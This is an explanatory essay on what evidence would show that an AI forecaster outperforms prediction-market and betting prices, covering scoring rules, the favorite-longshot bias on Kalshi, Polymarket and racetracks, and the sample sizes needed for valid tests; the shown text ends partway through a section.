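# What evidence would show that an AI's judgment beats an efficient human aggregate

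## Prices as forecasts, and what it means to beat one

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on future events. The usual contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so its price works as a forecast. A price of 40 cents implies a probability of about 40%. Bookmakers' odds and the median answer of a panel of experts also provide forecasts. Each of these is an aggregate, meaning one probability that combines many people's judgments.

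AI systems now compete with human aggregates. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, entered some in a play-money prediction market in January 2024. The company's head writes in the magazine Asterisk (2026) that they outperformed most human traders, even with models that look primitive today. But beating most traders falls far short of beating the price they jointly produce, and "beating" can mean several things.

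### From a price to a probability

A buyer who pays 40 cents for a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, and who thinks the event has a 40% chance, expects to break even. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher has a reason to buy, and anyone who thinks it is lower has a reason to sell. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) starts from this reading of the price as the market's consensus probability. Exchanges show two prices at any moment, the lowest at which a trader can buy and the highest at which a trader can sell, and the gap between them is the spread. Analysts usually take the midpoint, so a contract that one can buy at 42 cents and sell at 38 gets a probability of 40%.

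Bookmakers' odds need one more step, because the bookmaker builds a profit margin into them. The economist Karl Whelan works through a baseball example in his lecture notes, *Basics of Betting Markets* (2026). The decimal odds, which are the total payback on a winning 1-dollar bet, were 2.04 for the Toronto Blue Jays and 1.82 for the Baltimore Orioles. A bet at odds D breaks even if it wins a fraction 1/D of the time, which is 49% for Toronto and 55% for Baltimore. Those figures add up to 104%, but exactly one team wins, so the probabilities must add up to 100%. Dividing each figure by the total gives 47% for Toronto and 53% for Baltimore. The bookmaker's margin also follows from the total, since bettors get back 1/1.04 of what they stake, or about 96.2 cents per dollar, and the bookmaker keeps the other 3.8 cents.

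This division assumes that the bookmaker expects to keep the same share of every bet on the game, which is often false. Bets on unlikely outcomes tend to return less than bets on likely ones (the favorite-longshot bias), and Whelan warns that the division then gives longshots too high a probability. *Calculating The Bookmaker's Margin* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2023) showed that it also understates what bettors lose on average. Scoring an AI against "the odds" therefore depends on a modelling choice about how to convert those odds into probabilities.

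On an exchange, customers bet against each other rather than against a bookmaker. *Betting Exchanges and Prediction Markets* (Whelan, 2026) describes how the exchange earns its money from fees. Traders pay these fees and the spread in place of the margin built into bookmakers' odds.

### What makes a price efficient

Economists call a price efficient when it already reflects the available information, so that no betting rule earns a positive expected return after costs. Betting needs its own version of the idea, since the average bettor loses money. Thaler and Ziemba (1988), in *Anomalies*, proposed two. A betting market is weakly efficient if no bet in it has a positive expected value. It is strongly efficient if every bet on an event has the same expected loss, which must then equal the operator's take. In symbols, let outcome i have probability Pᵢ and decimal odds Dᵢ, and let the operator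 keep a share m of the stakes. Weak efficiency requires that PᵢDᵢ never exceed 1. Strong efficiency requires that PᵢDᵢ = 1 − m for every outcome, which is the assumption behind the baseball calculation. (Finance textbooks also speak of "weak form" efficiency, but they mean that past prices do not help to predict returns.)

A market can meet the weak definition and still have wrong prices. Suppose Toronto's true chance was 48.5%. An AI forecast of 48.5% would have been more accurate than the 47% implied by the odds. But a dollar bet on Toronto would have returned 0.485 × 2.04, or about 98.9 cents on average, so the AI's owner would have lost about a cent per dollar bet. The bet is profitable on average only if Toronto's true chance exceeds about 49%.

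Bets are a cleaner place to study all this than shares are. A share never expires. Its value today depends on the company's future cash flows and also on what somebody will pay for it tomorrow, so a researcher who thinks a share was overpriced has no final figure to check against. A bet, as Thaler and Ziemba point out, has a definite end at which its value becomes certain. Paul Tetlock used this property in a study of the exchange TradeSports, where contracts lasted one day and made a single payment: he could measure pricing error directly, as the difference between prices and final payoffs. Thaler and Ziemba add that quick, repeated feedback usually helps people learn, which gives betting markets a better chance than most of being efficient. (They went on to discuss several ways in which these markets are not.)

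*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) gives a theoretical reason to expect that prices always fall a little short of reflecting all available information. In its model, traders can pay a fixed cost to learn something about an asset's return. Those who pay buy on good news and sell on bad news. Their trades move the price, so everyone else can infer some of the news from it for free.

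Suppose the price revealed all the information that some traders had paid for. Those traders would have wasted their money, and they would stop paying. But if nobody pays, the price contains no information, and the first trader to buy some would profit from it. Neither situation can last. The market can settle between them because prices also move for reasons unrelated to the information (in the model, random changes in supply), so nobody can infer the information exactly from the price. The number of informed traders then settles where their advantage just covers the cost of the information. Grossman and Stiglitz call the result "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". They proved it for one tractable case, with normally distributed returns and a particular attitude to risk, and left the general version as a set of conjectures.

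If they are right, a healthy market's prices should be slightly wrong, by roughly as much as it costs someone to correct them. An AI that reads and weighs evidence more cheaply than people do could profit from that gap. That profit might not last, because in the same model cheaper information makes prices more informative, and an advantage shrinks when many traders can buy it. The argument is also not evidence for any particular AI, because it doesn't establish who holds the advantage at any given time.

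### How to score a probability

One outcome cannot show whether a probability was right. When an event with a 30% chance happens, a forecaster who said 90% looks better than one who correctly said 30%. Researchers therefore average a score over many questions. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the most common one, the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better.

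Take two questions. A forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that does not. The squared differences are 0.04 and 0.09, and the Brier score is their average, 0.065. If the market prices were 60 and 40 cents, the market's score is the average of 0.16 and 0.16, which is 0.16. Somebody who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25. (Some papers, Gu and colleagues' among them, add up the squared differences for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles every figure, and they flip the sign so that higher is better.)

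Squaring the difference has a purpose. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports r. The expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when r equals p, so forecasters do best in expectation by reporting what they believe. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Absolute error lacks it. A forecaster whose belief is 70% has an expected absolute error of 0.42 when reporting 70% but only 0.30 when reporting 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. A contest that scored AI systems this way would favor the overconfident ones.

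The same formula gives a forecaster's edge over the price on a given question. If the true probability is p, the price is q and the forecast is f, the edge is the expected difference in Brier score, (q − p)² − (f − p)². For the Toronto game, if the AI's 48.5% is exactly right and the odds imply 47%, the edge is about 0.0002. Edges that bettors would care about are tiny on this scale, where a 50% forecast on a coin flip scores 0.25.

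Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given 10% happen 10% of the time. Stephan Kolassa gives an example with 64 forecasts. Of the 12 events given 75%, 9 happened, exactly matching the forecast. Of the 16 given 25%, only 3 happened, or 19%. Of the 8 given 0%, 2 happened. The Brier score for all 64 forecasts is 0.199, which equals uncertainty plus reliability minus resolution. Uncertainty (0.249) measures how unpredictable the events were as a group, given that 30 of the 64 happened. Reliability (0.012) is the penalty for bad calibration. Resolution (0.061) is the credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones.

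The split explains why good calibration alone proves little. A forecaster who answered 47% to all 64 questions would have been almost perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.249, because that answer does not separate the events that happened from those that did not. When a developer advertises a well-calibrated AI, readers also need to know how much resolution it has.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

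People who announce that an AI "beats the market" may have any of these in mind:

- The AI is more accurate than the price. Over many questions, its expected score under a proper scoring rule is better.
- The AI is informative beyond the price. Someone who already has the price can improve on it by also using the AI's forecast.
- The AI is profitable after costs. A betting rule based on its forecasts earns money once it has paid the fees, the spread and the slippage (the worsening of the price as an order uses up the offers available).
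- The AI is better than expert humans, such as specialists in the subject or superforecasters, people selected for outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

None of these guarantees the others, and small examples are enough to pull them apart.

Suppose the price is always 50 cents over a long run of questions, and the true chance is 60% for half of them and 40% for the other half. An AI can tell the two halves apart but exaggerates greatly, answering 90% and 10%. By the formula above, the expected Brier score is 0.25 for the price and 0.33 for the AI, so the AI is less accurate. Its answers are still informative, because a reader who has learned to treat 90% as 60% and 10% as 40% would score 0.24 and beat the price. A trader could also profit, before costs, by buying at 50 cents whenever the AI answers 90%, since those contracts are worth 60 cents on average. Gu and colleagues use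 this case, with a forecast of 90%, a price of 50 cents and a true chance of 60%, to show that an inaccurate forecaster can profit.

They also give an example of the reverse, in which a more accurate forecaster loses money even without fees. An event has three possible outcomes, whose true chances are 5%, 10% and 85%. The market prices them at 10, 89 and 1 cents, and the forecaster gives them 61%, 39% and 0%. Both are far from the truth, but the forecaster is slightly closer by the Brier score. If the forecaster bets where it disagrees most with the market, it buys the first outcome, paying 10 cents for a contract worth 5. The numbers are contrived, but the problem also arises in practice. Gu and colleagues note that on a leaderboard that turned AI forecasts into trades, every AI agent lost money, although several had better scores than the market. Returns depend heavily on how a forecaster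 converts probabilities into bets.

A forecast can be more accurate than the market price without adding any information about the event. Suppose that contracts priced at 10 cents pay off only 7% of the time. A program that forecasts 7% whenever the price is 10 cents will outscore the market, whatever the question is about. It only recalibrates the price to correct a known bias. To credit an AI with insight, we therefore have to rule out recalibration as the reason it beat the market.

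A forecast can also be skillful without adding information to the price. Whelan (2026), in *Efficiencies and Favourite-Longshot Bias*, rated European soccer teams with the Elo system, a method from chess that raises a team's rating after wins and lowers it after losses. The ratings alone explained about 9% of the variation in match results, and probabilities from bookmakers' odds explained about 12%. Adding the ratings to the odds raised the share explained by only 0.03 percentage points, so the odds already contained practically all the useful information in the ratings.

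The comparison with experts depends on how good the price is. If the price is more accurate than the experts, an AI that can see it can outperform them by submitting it unchanged, without any judgment of its own. When few people trade, the price can be easy to beat. *Asterisk* recounts that in 2021 the exchange Kalshi ran weekly contracts on COVID-19 that averaged only $8,000 of trading each. One asked whether German cases would exceed 35,000 in a week of late December. A week before the Omicron variant hit, it traded at 3%, and the answer turned out to be yes. Events with a 3% chance do sometimes happen, so one miss is only weak evidence that the prices were poor. But an AI that outscored prices like these would still have to show that it could outscore an epidemiologist.

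### Why the aggregate is harder to beat than its members

Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 90% and 50%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13. The average of their forecasts, 70%, scores 0.09. If the event had not happened, their scores would have been 0.81 and 0.25, an average of 0.53, and the averaged forecast would have scored 0.49. In both cases, the averaged forecast's score is 0.04 better than the forecasters' average score.

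For any group, expert or not, and any outcome, the members' average Brier score equals the score of their average forecast plus the variance of their forecasts (here 0.2², or 0.04). So the average forecast can never do worse than the members do on average, and the more they disagree, the bigger its lead. An AI can therefore do much better than the typical member of a crowd and still do worse than the crowd's average forecast. The average doesn't necessarily beat the best member, though. In the example, the forecaster at 90% did much better than the average when the event happened.

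A market price may improve on a plain average of traders' beliefs. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, modelled traders who each stake an amount proportional to their wealth and to the gap between their belief and the price. Purchases and sales then balance when the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. With beliefs of 50%, 60% and 90%, and twice as much money behind the 90% as behind each of the others, the price is 72.5 cents, while a plain average would be 67%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that if people with a history of accurate judgment grow richer over time, their beliefs will count for more in the price.

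Wolfers and Zitzewitz were replying to a skeptical paper, Manski's *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004), which had shown that if traders do not mind risk, a price need not equal their average belief. Such traders bet everything they have. At 33 cents, a buyer's money pays for twice as many contracts as a seller with the same money can cover, so the market balances only when sellers outnumber buyers two to one. The price therefore depends on where traders' beliefs divide in that ratio. Wolfers and Zitzewitz accept the logic but think the assumption extreme. They find that when traders are ordinarily cautious about risk and disagree moderately, the price is typically within a percentage point of the average belief, with the largest gaps at prices near 0 or 1 dollar. Their version seems more realistic, but very low and very high prices still call for some care.

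Averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares. If all the traders rely on the same faulty poll, their beliefs vary little and the average is about as wrong as they are. An AI has its best chance of beating an aggregate on questions like that, provided it did not learn from the same poll.

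## How accurate betting prices are, and where they go wrong

Horse racing has the longest record of an error that bettors share. Under the pari-mutuel system used at American tracks, all bets go into a pool, the track takes a cut, and the winning bets divide the rest. A horse's odds therefore depend only on its share of the money. If the odds were strongly efficient, that share would equal the horse's chance of winning.

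Griffith (1949), in *Odds Adjustments by American Horse Race Bettors*, compared how often horses won with what their odds implied. He used 519 races from the 1947 spring meetings at Churchill Downs, Belmont and Hialeah, plus more races for some ranges of odds. Griffith, a psychologist, read the odds as the crowd's subjective probability, and he found that the crowd overrated longshots and underrated favorites. Mukhtar Ali found the same pattern in 1977, in more than 20,000 races.

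*Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) used far more data, covering all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001. Betting at random lost 23% of the money staked. Betting on the favorite in every race lost only 5.5%, while betting on horses at 100/1 or longer lost 61%. At 100/1, a winning $1 bet makes a profit of $100, so a bettor breaks even if the horse wins one race in 101. A loss of 61% means that it wins about one in 260. The bias was just as clear in 2.7 million Australian starts and 380,000 British ones, although in Britain bookmakers set the odds. The exceptions that Snowberg and Wolfers list come from studies of about 7,000 races in Hong Kong and Japan.

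Some older findings did not hold up in the larger sample. Thaler and Ziemba had suggested in *Anomalies* that bets on extreme favorites make money, but Snowberg and Wolfers found no such profit in any of their data. Earlier studies had also concluded that bettors turn to longer shots in the last race of the day to try to win back their losses, but in ten years of American races, the last race looked much like the others. By Thaler and Ziemba's definitions, racetrack odds are therefore weakly efficient, at least against simple betting rules based on the odds, but far from strongly efficient.

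### Why longshots cost too much

Bettors may overpay for longshots because they misjudge small probabilities, or because they enjoy risk and will pay extra for a small chance of a large win. If 100/1 horses win one time in 260, bettors may think the chance is one in 101, or they may know the true chance and like the gamble anyway. Data on simple bets cannot show which explanation is right, because an economist can fit any pattern of returns exactly with either a curve of misjudged probabilities or a curve of tastes for risk.

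Snowberg and Wolfers separated the two explanations with combination bets. An exacta pays if the bettor names the first two horses in the right order. If horse A is at 4/1 and horse B is at 9/1, their odds imply chances of 1/5 and 1/10. If A wins, the usual approximation treats the contest for second place as a race without A, which gives B a chance of (1/10)/(1 − 1/5), or 1/8. Bettors who misjudge probabilities but don't care about risk multiply the two chances and get 1/5 × 1/8 = 1/40, so the exacta should pay 39/1. For B first and A second, the same calculation gives 1/10 × 2/9 = 1/45, or 44/1. The actual odds for such pairs averaged 39/1 and 44/1.

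Bettors who like risk accept poor returns on 39/1 horses, so they should accept poor returns on this exacta too, and it should pay less than 39/1. Over 197,551 exactas, predictions that assumed bettors misjudge probabilities missed the actual price by 28% on average, while predictions that assumed they like risk missed by 34%. For trifectas, which require the first three horses in order, the errors were 57% and 100%. This is good evidence against a simple taste for risk, but it assumes that bettors judge an exacta step by step. If they misjudge its overall probability directly, both theories predict the same odds. Neither theory fits well when both horses are longshots.

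Private information can also explain the bias, without any mistakes or special tastes among bettors. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) start from the fact that bettors in a pool don't know what other informed bettors are doing at the same moment. Suppose two horses look equally good, and each bettor has an independent tip that is right 60% of the time and bets a dollar on it. If 100 people bet and split 60 to 40, the pool's odds imply a 60% chance for the more popular horse. But 20 more tips point to that horse than to the other, so its true chance is more than 99.9%. If only three people bet and split two to one, the odds imply 67% and the true chance is 60%. So favorites are underpriced when there is plenty of private information, and the bias can reverse when there is little.

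The people who run the betting may also contribute. Tracks show bettors an expert estimate of the odds when betting opens. *Parallax and Tax* (2019) models a broker who takes a cut of the bets and can mislead the bettors. If the cost of deception rises steeply enough with its size, the broker will exaggerate the chances of longshots and play down those of favorites. (In its racetrack data, favorites at even odds returned 85 cents per dollar and 30/1 longshots much less.)

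Whelan shows in his lecture notes that a bookmaker without competitors can produce the bias without deceiving anybody. Let p be the true chance, p + δ the most optimistic bettors' estimate of it, and μ the bookmaker's costs per dollar staked. The odds that are most profitable for the bookmaker then return √((1 − μ)p/(p + δ)) per dollar to bettors on average. With no costs and δ at five percentage points, that is 95 cents for an even chance and 71 cents for a 5% chance. Five extra points add only a tenth to a 50% chance but double a 5% chance, so the bookmaker can charge optimists much more for the longshot.

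These explanations differ on who should be buying longshots and which markets should show the bias. Racetrack odds contain little information about either, but modern exchange records offer a good deal because they list each trade.

### Who loses on Kalshi

Kalshi opened in 2021 as the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) studied 46,282 of its contracts, on 12,403 events, up to April 2025. The study excluded contracts with less than $1,000 of trading and markets open for less than a day, and recorded one price a day for up to ten days before closing. The prices were informative, and their average error shrank as closing approached. But cheap contracts won less often than their prices implied. In a straight-line fit to the Yes contracts, the win rate was about 1.6 percentage points below the price at 5 cents, level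 with it near 50 cents, and 1.5 points above it at 95 cents.

Errors of that size are mostly harmless to someone who only wants a rough probability, but they cost buyers of longshots a large share of their stake. A 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time loses 40% of the stake on average, while the opposite contract, which costs 95 cents and wins 97% of the time, gains only 2%. In the Kalshi data, contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% on average, and contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. The average contract lost 20% before fees, even though every dollar one trader lost went to another, because this average counts a 5-cent contract as heavily as a 95-cent one.

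Kalshi's records also show which trader posted each offer (the maker) and which accepted it (the taker). Takers lost 31.5% on the average contract, and makers lost 9.6%. Takers accept a worse price to trade immediately, and in the period studied only they paid fees. But both groups did worst on cheap contracts, so the bias cannot come only from takers' impatience.

Bürgi and colleagues built a model to see what would reproduce these losses. Traders in the model disagree, and on average they give an event of probability p a chance of p + β(0.5 − p). If β is zero, beliefs are right on average, and the model predicts that makers should profit, and profit most on cheap contracts, which is the opposite of what happened. The model fit best with a fairly small misjudgment, a β between 0.06 and 0.12. At 0.09, traders believe on average that a 5% event has a 9% chance.

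*The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets* (Becker, 2026) examined a larger set of Kalshi trades, 72.1 million from 2021 to 2025, worth $18.26 billion. Takers lost 1.12% and makers gained as much. Contracts priced at 5 cents won 4.18% of the time, a milder bias than Bürgi and colleagues found. The two studies weight trades differently, and Becker's period includes far more of Kalshi's sports betting, which began in early 2025.

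Becker also compared Yes and No contracts at the same price. Buying Yes at 1 cent lost 41% on average, while buying No at 1 cent gained 23%. Traders seem to like betting that something will happen, whatever the odds. If they simply overrated small chances, both bets should have lost money. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) similarly found, in 41.6 million Kalshi trades, that traders overbet Yes in markets that mostly settle No. The surplus from those bets helps cover what market makers lose to better-informed traders. A preference for Yes may also explain why, according to the line Bürgi and colleagues fitted to Kalshi's entertainment markets, Yes contracts are overpriced by one to three cents at every price, even for favorites.

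### Polymarket, and how to count contracts

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, used the largest sample of all, 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts on the exchange Polymarket from November 2022 to March 2026. For each purchase in a market that later settled, they calculated what the buyer would have earned, before fees, by holding the contract to the end.

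Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 47 cents to a gain of 8. Purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents per dollar, with a much narrower interval of 0.60 to 1.07. The estimate for cheap contracts is imprecise because a 1-cent contract that wins pays a hundred times its price, so a few unexpected wins can change the total substantially. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe excluded the contracts priced nearest 0 and 1 dollar, purchases below 10 cents lost 23.8 cents per dollar and the interval no longer included zero.

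The average longshot on Polymarket cost 1.17 cents and was worth about 0.94 cents, so an error of 0.23 percentage points produced a 19% loss. Correcting that error would improve a forecaster's Brier score by only about 0.000005 per question. The larger errors were in the middle of the price range. With every contract counted equally, those bought at around 60 cents paid off 7.3 percentage points more often than their prices implied. Correcting that would improve the score by about 0.005, a thousand times as much. In a contest scored on accuracy, a forecaster would therefore gain much more from correcting mid-range prices than longshot prices, despite the large percentage losses on longshots.

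The longshot result also depends on what counts as one observation. Polymarket groups related contracts under one event, such as "Presidential Election Winner 2024", which had a separate contract for each candidate. Suppose one event has a single contract whose longshot purchases gain 20%, and another has nine contracts whose longshot purchases each lose 10%. Weighting each contract equally gives an average loss of 7%, while weighting each event equally gives an average gain of 5% on the same purchases.

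Something similar happens in the real data, and Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe traced it by changing one set of weights at a time:

- With every contract counted equally, longshots lose 6.3%.
- With every event counted equally, and the contracts within it sharing its weight equally, they gain 4.0%. Events with many contracts have poor longshot returns, and they no longer count many times over.
- With the contracts inside each event weighted by the money spent on them, the gain is 4.1%, so this step hardly matters.
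- With the events also weighted by money, longshots lose 19.3%. Bettors spend most on longshots in the events where longshots do worst.

The 4.1% gain is less solid than its confidence interval (1.3% to 6.9%) suggests. Events with two to five contracts make up under a tenth of the total, but their longshots gained 47% on average. The other events together lost about 0.4%. Raising the cutoff for a longshot from 10 cents to 15 also turns the average event's gain into a 1% loss. The return per dollar spent is negative at every cutoff tested, which makes it the better guide to how bettors fared, despite its wide interval. Still, none of these figures is the single correct one. Contracts on the same election rise and fall together, so treating them as separate tests counts one surprise many times.

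Results by category vary even more:

| Category | Longshots, contracts equal | Longshots, per dollar | Favorites, contracts equal | Favorites, per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | −16.3% | −46.2% | +1.04% | +1.42% |
| Crypto | −14.8% | −12.6% | +0.64% | +0.54% |
| Sports | +2.4% | +18.1% | −0.23% | +0.14% |
| Finance | −2.6% | −72.4% | +0.09% | +1.83% |
| Weather | −25.2% | +24.7% | +0.50% | +0.03% |

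In politics and crypto, longshots lose and favorites gain by either method, and all the confidence intervals exclude zero. Sports doesn't show this pattern. The confidence interval for its longshot gain per dollar (−75% to +111%) is too wide to show whether longshots gain or lose, but its prices stay closer to the actual frequencies across the whole range.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe do not identify the cause of the difference. One plausible cause is that Polymarket traders can compare the price on a match with bookmakers' odds and profit if they disagree, while a question about a cabinet appointment has few outside prices to compare. A market can still be biased when it is about sport, since horse racing has one of the clearest biases on record.

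The account records allow a more direct test of the explanations. If the bias came from a group of people who love long odds, that group should bear most of the losses. The tenth of accounts with the strongest past taste for longshots did make 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases, but they lost 22.0% on them, close to the 20.3% that everyone else lost. Inexperience doesn't fully explain the bias either, because the most experienced fifth of accounts still lost 21.6%.

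The theory that bettors misjudge small probabilities fits the Polymarket data only partly, since the largest errors are in the middle of the price range and sports traders seem not to make them. The information theory has some support, because longshots lost 28.7% in the markets with the most previous trading and 4.1% in those with the least. That is roughly what one would expect if the bias grows with the number of informed bettors, though these figures come without confidence intervals. I think the evidence is too weak to favor one explanation, and several causes probably operate at once, in proportions that vary by market.

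### How the bias changes as an event approaches

Prices can also differ from probabilities because buyers have to wait for the payout. A contract that is 95% likely to pay a dollar in a year is worth less than 95 cents today, because the buyer could earn interest elsewhere. Page and Clemen used this to explain a favorite-longshot bias on the exchange InTrade. They found the bias in contracts far from closing, but no significant error in contracts close to closing. Kalshi's bias needs a different explanation, because Bürgi and colleagues measured it within ten days of closing and found it even on the last day.

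Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied 2,189 events from December 2025 to July 2026. In each event, traders bet on the day's highest temperature in one of ten cities, with a contract for each range of temperatures. Qiu and Qiu tracked prices hour by hour, from 48 hours to one hour before the day's peak, and compared them with the outcomes.

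Two days ahead, longshots were overpriced by about 0.9 percentage points. That error faded as the day approached and briefly reversed. Unusually, favorites priced between 75 and 95 cents became overpriced in the last 12 hours, by about 10 points at six hours before the peak. Traders apparently ruled out the unlikely temperatures correctly and then trusted the remaining front-runner too much.

In the July data, betting against these favorites returned 51% after fees, but on only 184 trades and with an interval from 2% to 103%. That return also assumes average trade prices, which a real bettor might not have got. Betting against the longshots won 97.8% of the time and still lost a little money. The overall forecasts kept improving towards the peak even as the forecasts for the favorites got worse, because few contracts were in the affected range. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's average for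 weather favorites, which starts at 90 cents and covers all hours, does not show the problem.

### Which markets are hardest to beat

The evidence that heavy trading removes these errors is weak. On Kalshi, the bias was largest in the least-traded fifth of contracts, and more trading made little difference among the rest. On Polymarket, it was largest where trading had been heaviest. *Asterisk* compared volume with accuracy on both exchanges and found that busier markets were more accurate among those lasting 90 days or more, about a quarter of its sample, but found no significant relationship among shorter markets.

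This may be partly because even busy markets are small by the standards of finance. The top tenth of Kalshi contracts averaged about $526,000 of trading each, and the next tenth only $36,000. Makers who bought Kalshi contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, so the market was not efficient by the weak definition. But the return on a single contract had a standard deviation of 33%, and a large investor would have struggled to find enough sellers at those prices. The error may also be shrinking, since the bias Bürgi and colleagues measured in early 2025 was less than half as large as in 2024.

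Polymarket's sports prices look the hardest to improve on with a simple rule. Its politics and crypto prices have errors regular enough that a forecaster could beat them slightly without knowing anything about politics or crypto. Kalshi's political markets show a weaker and less certain bias, so the bias does not depend on topic alone. Thinly traded questions, such as *Asterisk*'s COVID-19 markets, are probably the easiest to beat, but these studies leave out many of them or give them almost no weight in the averages.

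All these studies group contracts by price, so they can detect only errors shared by contracts at the same price. The market in the earlier example, which prices everything at 50 cents when half the events have a 60% chance and half have 40%, would pass every test in this section because its contracts pay off exactly half the time. An AI that could tell the two halves apart would have an edge of 0.01 on each question, twice the gain from correcting Polymarket's prices near 60 cents.

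## How much data a test needs, and how rare real edges are

An AI that can tell the 60% events from the 40% events in that market has an edge of 0.01. That is large for a prediction market, but demonstrating it reliably would take about 600 questions with known outcomes, and smaller edges would take thousands. Few people who try to beat a market have a lasting edge, so an AI that passes a standard test may still be more likely to have been lucky than to have a real edge.

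### How many questions it takes

Suppose a contract is priced at 50 cents, the AI gives the event a 55% chance, and the true probability is 55%. The AI's Brier score is better than the price's by 0.0475 if the event happens and worse by 0.0525 if it doesn't. On average the AI gains 0.0025 per question, but luck moves the result on any one question by about twenty times as much.

In general, let the price be q, let the AI's probability be p = q + d, and suppose p is correct. Write X = 1 if the event happens and X = 0 if not. The AI's gain on the question is

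(q − X)² − (p − X)² = d² + 2d(X − p).

X equals p on average, so the last term averages zero and the mean gain is d². Only the last term is random, and the standard deviation of X is √(p(1 − p)), so the gain has a standard deviation of 2d√(p(1 − p)) for positive d.

Anyone designing a test has to choose two error rates. The significance threshold, usually 5%, is the chance that an AI with no true gain passes by luck. Power is the chance that an AI with a true gain passes, and researchers often aim for 80%. Averaging over n independent questions divides the standard deviation by √n, which gives the standard error of the average. To pass at the 5% threshold, the average gain must exceed 1.645 standard errors. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true mean has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, or about 2.486 in all. Setting d² equal to 2.486 standard errors and solving for n gives

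n = 2.486² × 4p(1 − p)/d², or about 6.18/d² when p is near 0.5.

With a five-point disagreement (d = 0.05), the test needs about 2,470 questions. With three points, it needs about 6,870.

Luck matters less on questions far from 50%, so at p = 10%, testing a disagreement of the same size takes only about a third as many questions. But disagreements also tend to be smaller there. By this formula, it would take about 44,000 independent contracts to demonstrate the edge from correcting the 0.23-point error in Polymarket's average longshot price.

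In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) give a much lower number for their benchmark, which scores AI agents against Polymarket prices. They calculated that about 350 forecasts are enough to detect a Brier gain of 0.02 with 80% power. But to gain 0.02, an AI needs to disagree with the price by about 14 points, and be correct, on question after question. They also estimate that detecting a gain of 0.01 takes roughly four times as many rounds. That is true if the AI's disagreements stay the same size but it is right less often. If the AI's probabilities are correct, a smaller gain comes from smaller disagreements, so luck affects the score difference less, and halving the gain only doubles the number of questions needed.

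Real tests are often small. In early 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a contest in which 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions, and a team of ten professionals answered 99 of them. A 297-question test against market prices would have 80% power only if the AI's disagreements with the market averaged about 14 percentage points and were right. With 99 questions, the average disagreement would have to exceed 20 points.

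### Why a simple bet needs fewer questions

Bets can also test the same forecasts. Ignoring costs, the test buys one Yes contract whenever the AI's forecast is above the price and one No contract whenever it is below. A Yes contract bought at q gains X − q, which has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The ratio of mean to standard deviation is twice that of the Brier gain. The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of this ratio, so the bets need only a quarter as many.

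| Correct disagreement with the price | Mean Brier gain | Questions needed, Brier score | Questions needed, fixed-size bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.01 | 620 | 155 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 2,470 | 620 |
| 3 points | 0.0009 | 6,870 | 1,720 |
| 1 point | 0.0001 | 61,800 | 15,500 |

Bets need fewer questions than the Brier score, even though the outcomes are the same, because they test only the direction of the AI's disagreement with the price, while the score also tests its size. In the 50-cent example, the bets make money if the contracts pay off more than 50% of the time. The AI's Brier score beats the price's only if they pay off more than 52.5% of the time, because only then is the AI's 55% closer to the truth than the price's 50%. The true rate of 55% is five points above the first threshold but only two and a half points above the second. With the same random variation and half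 the margin, the score needs four times as many questions.

The overconfident AI described earlier, which gives 90% and 10% to events whose true chances are 60% and 40%, would probably pass the betting test within a couple of hundred questions. But it would fail the Brier test however long the test ran, because its scores are worse than the price's.

The Brier test is also much harder to pass by luck. If the price is exactly right and the AI's five-point disagreements with it are random, the AI will still pass the betting test 5% of the time, by design. But its Brier score will be worse than the price's by 0.0025 per question on average, and over 2,470 questions it would pass the Brier test less than once in 10,000 attempts.

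Fixed-size bets reduce the number of questions needed only if the disagreements are similar in size. Suppose all the prices are 50 cents, and the AI correctly disagrees by one point on nine questions in ten and by 20 points on the tenth. With fixed-size bets, most of the money goes on questions where the AI has almost no extra knowledge, and the test needs about 1,800 questions. The Brier score gives the large disagreements more weight and needs about 1,300. A researcher should therefore choose the test before seeing the results, based on where they expect the AI to have an edge.

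### Related questions count as fewer

All these numbers assume independent questions, but market questions are seldom independent. In Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data, the 614,883 contracts traded on Polymarket belonged to only 255,427 events. One event had 144 contracts. Sports events averaged five contracts each, so 2,470 sports contracts would come from only about 500 events.

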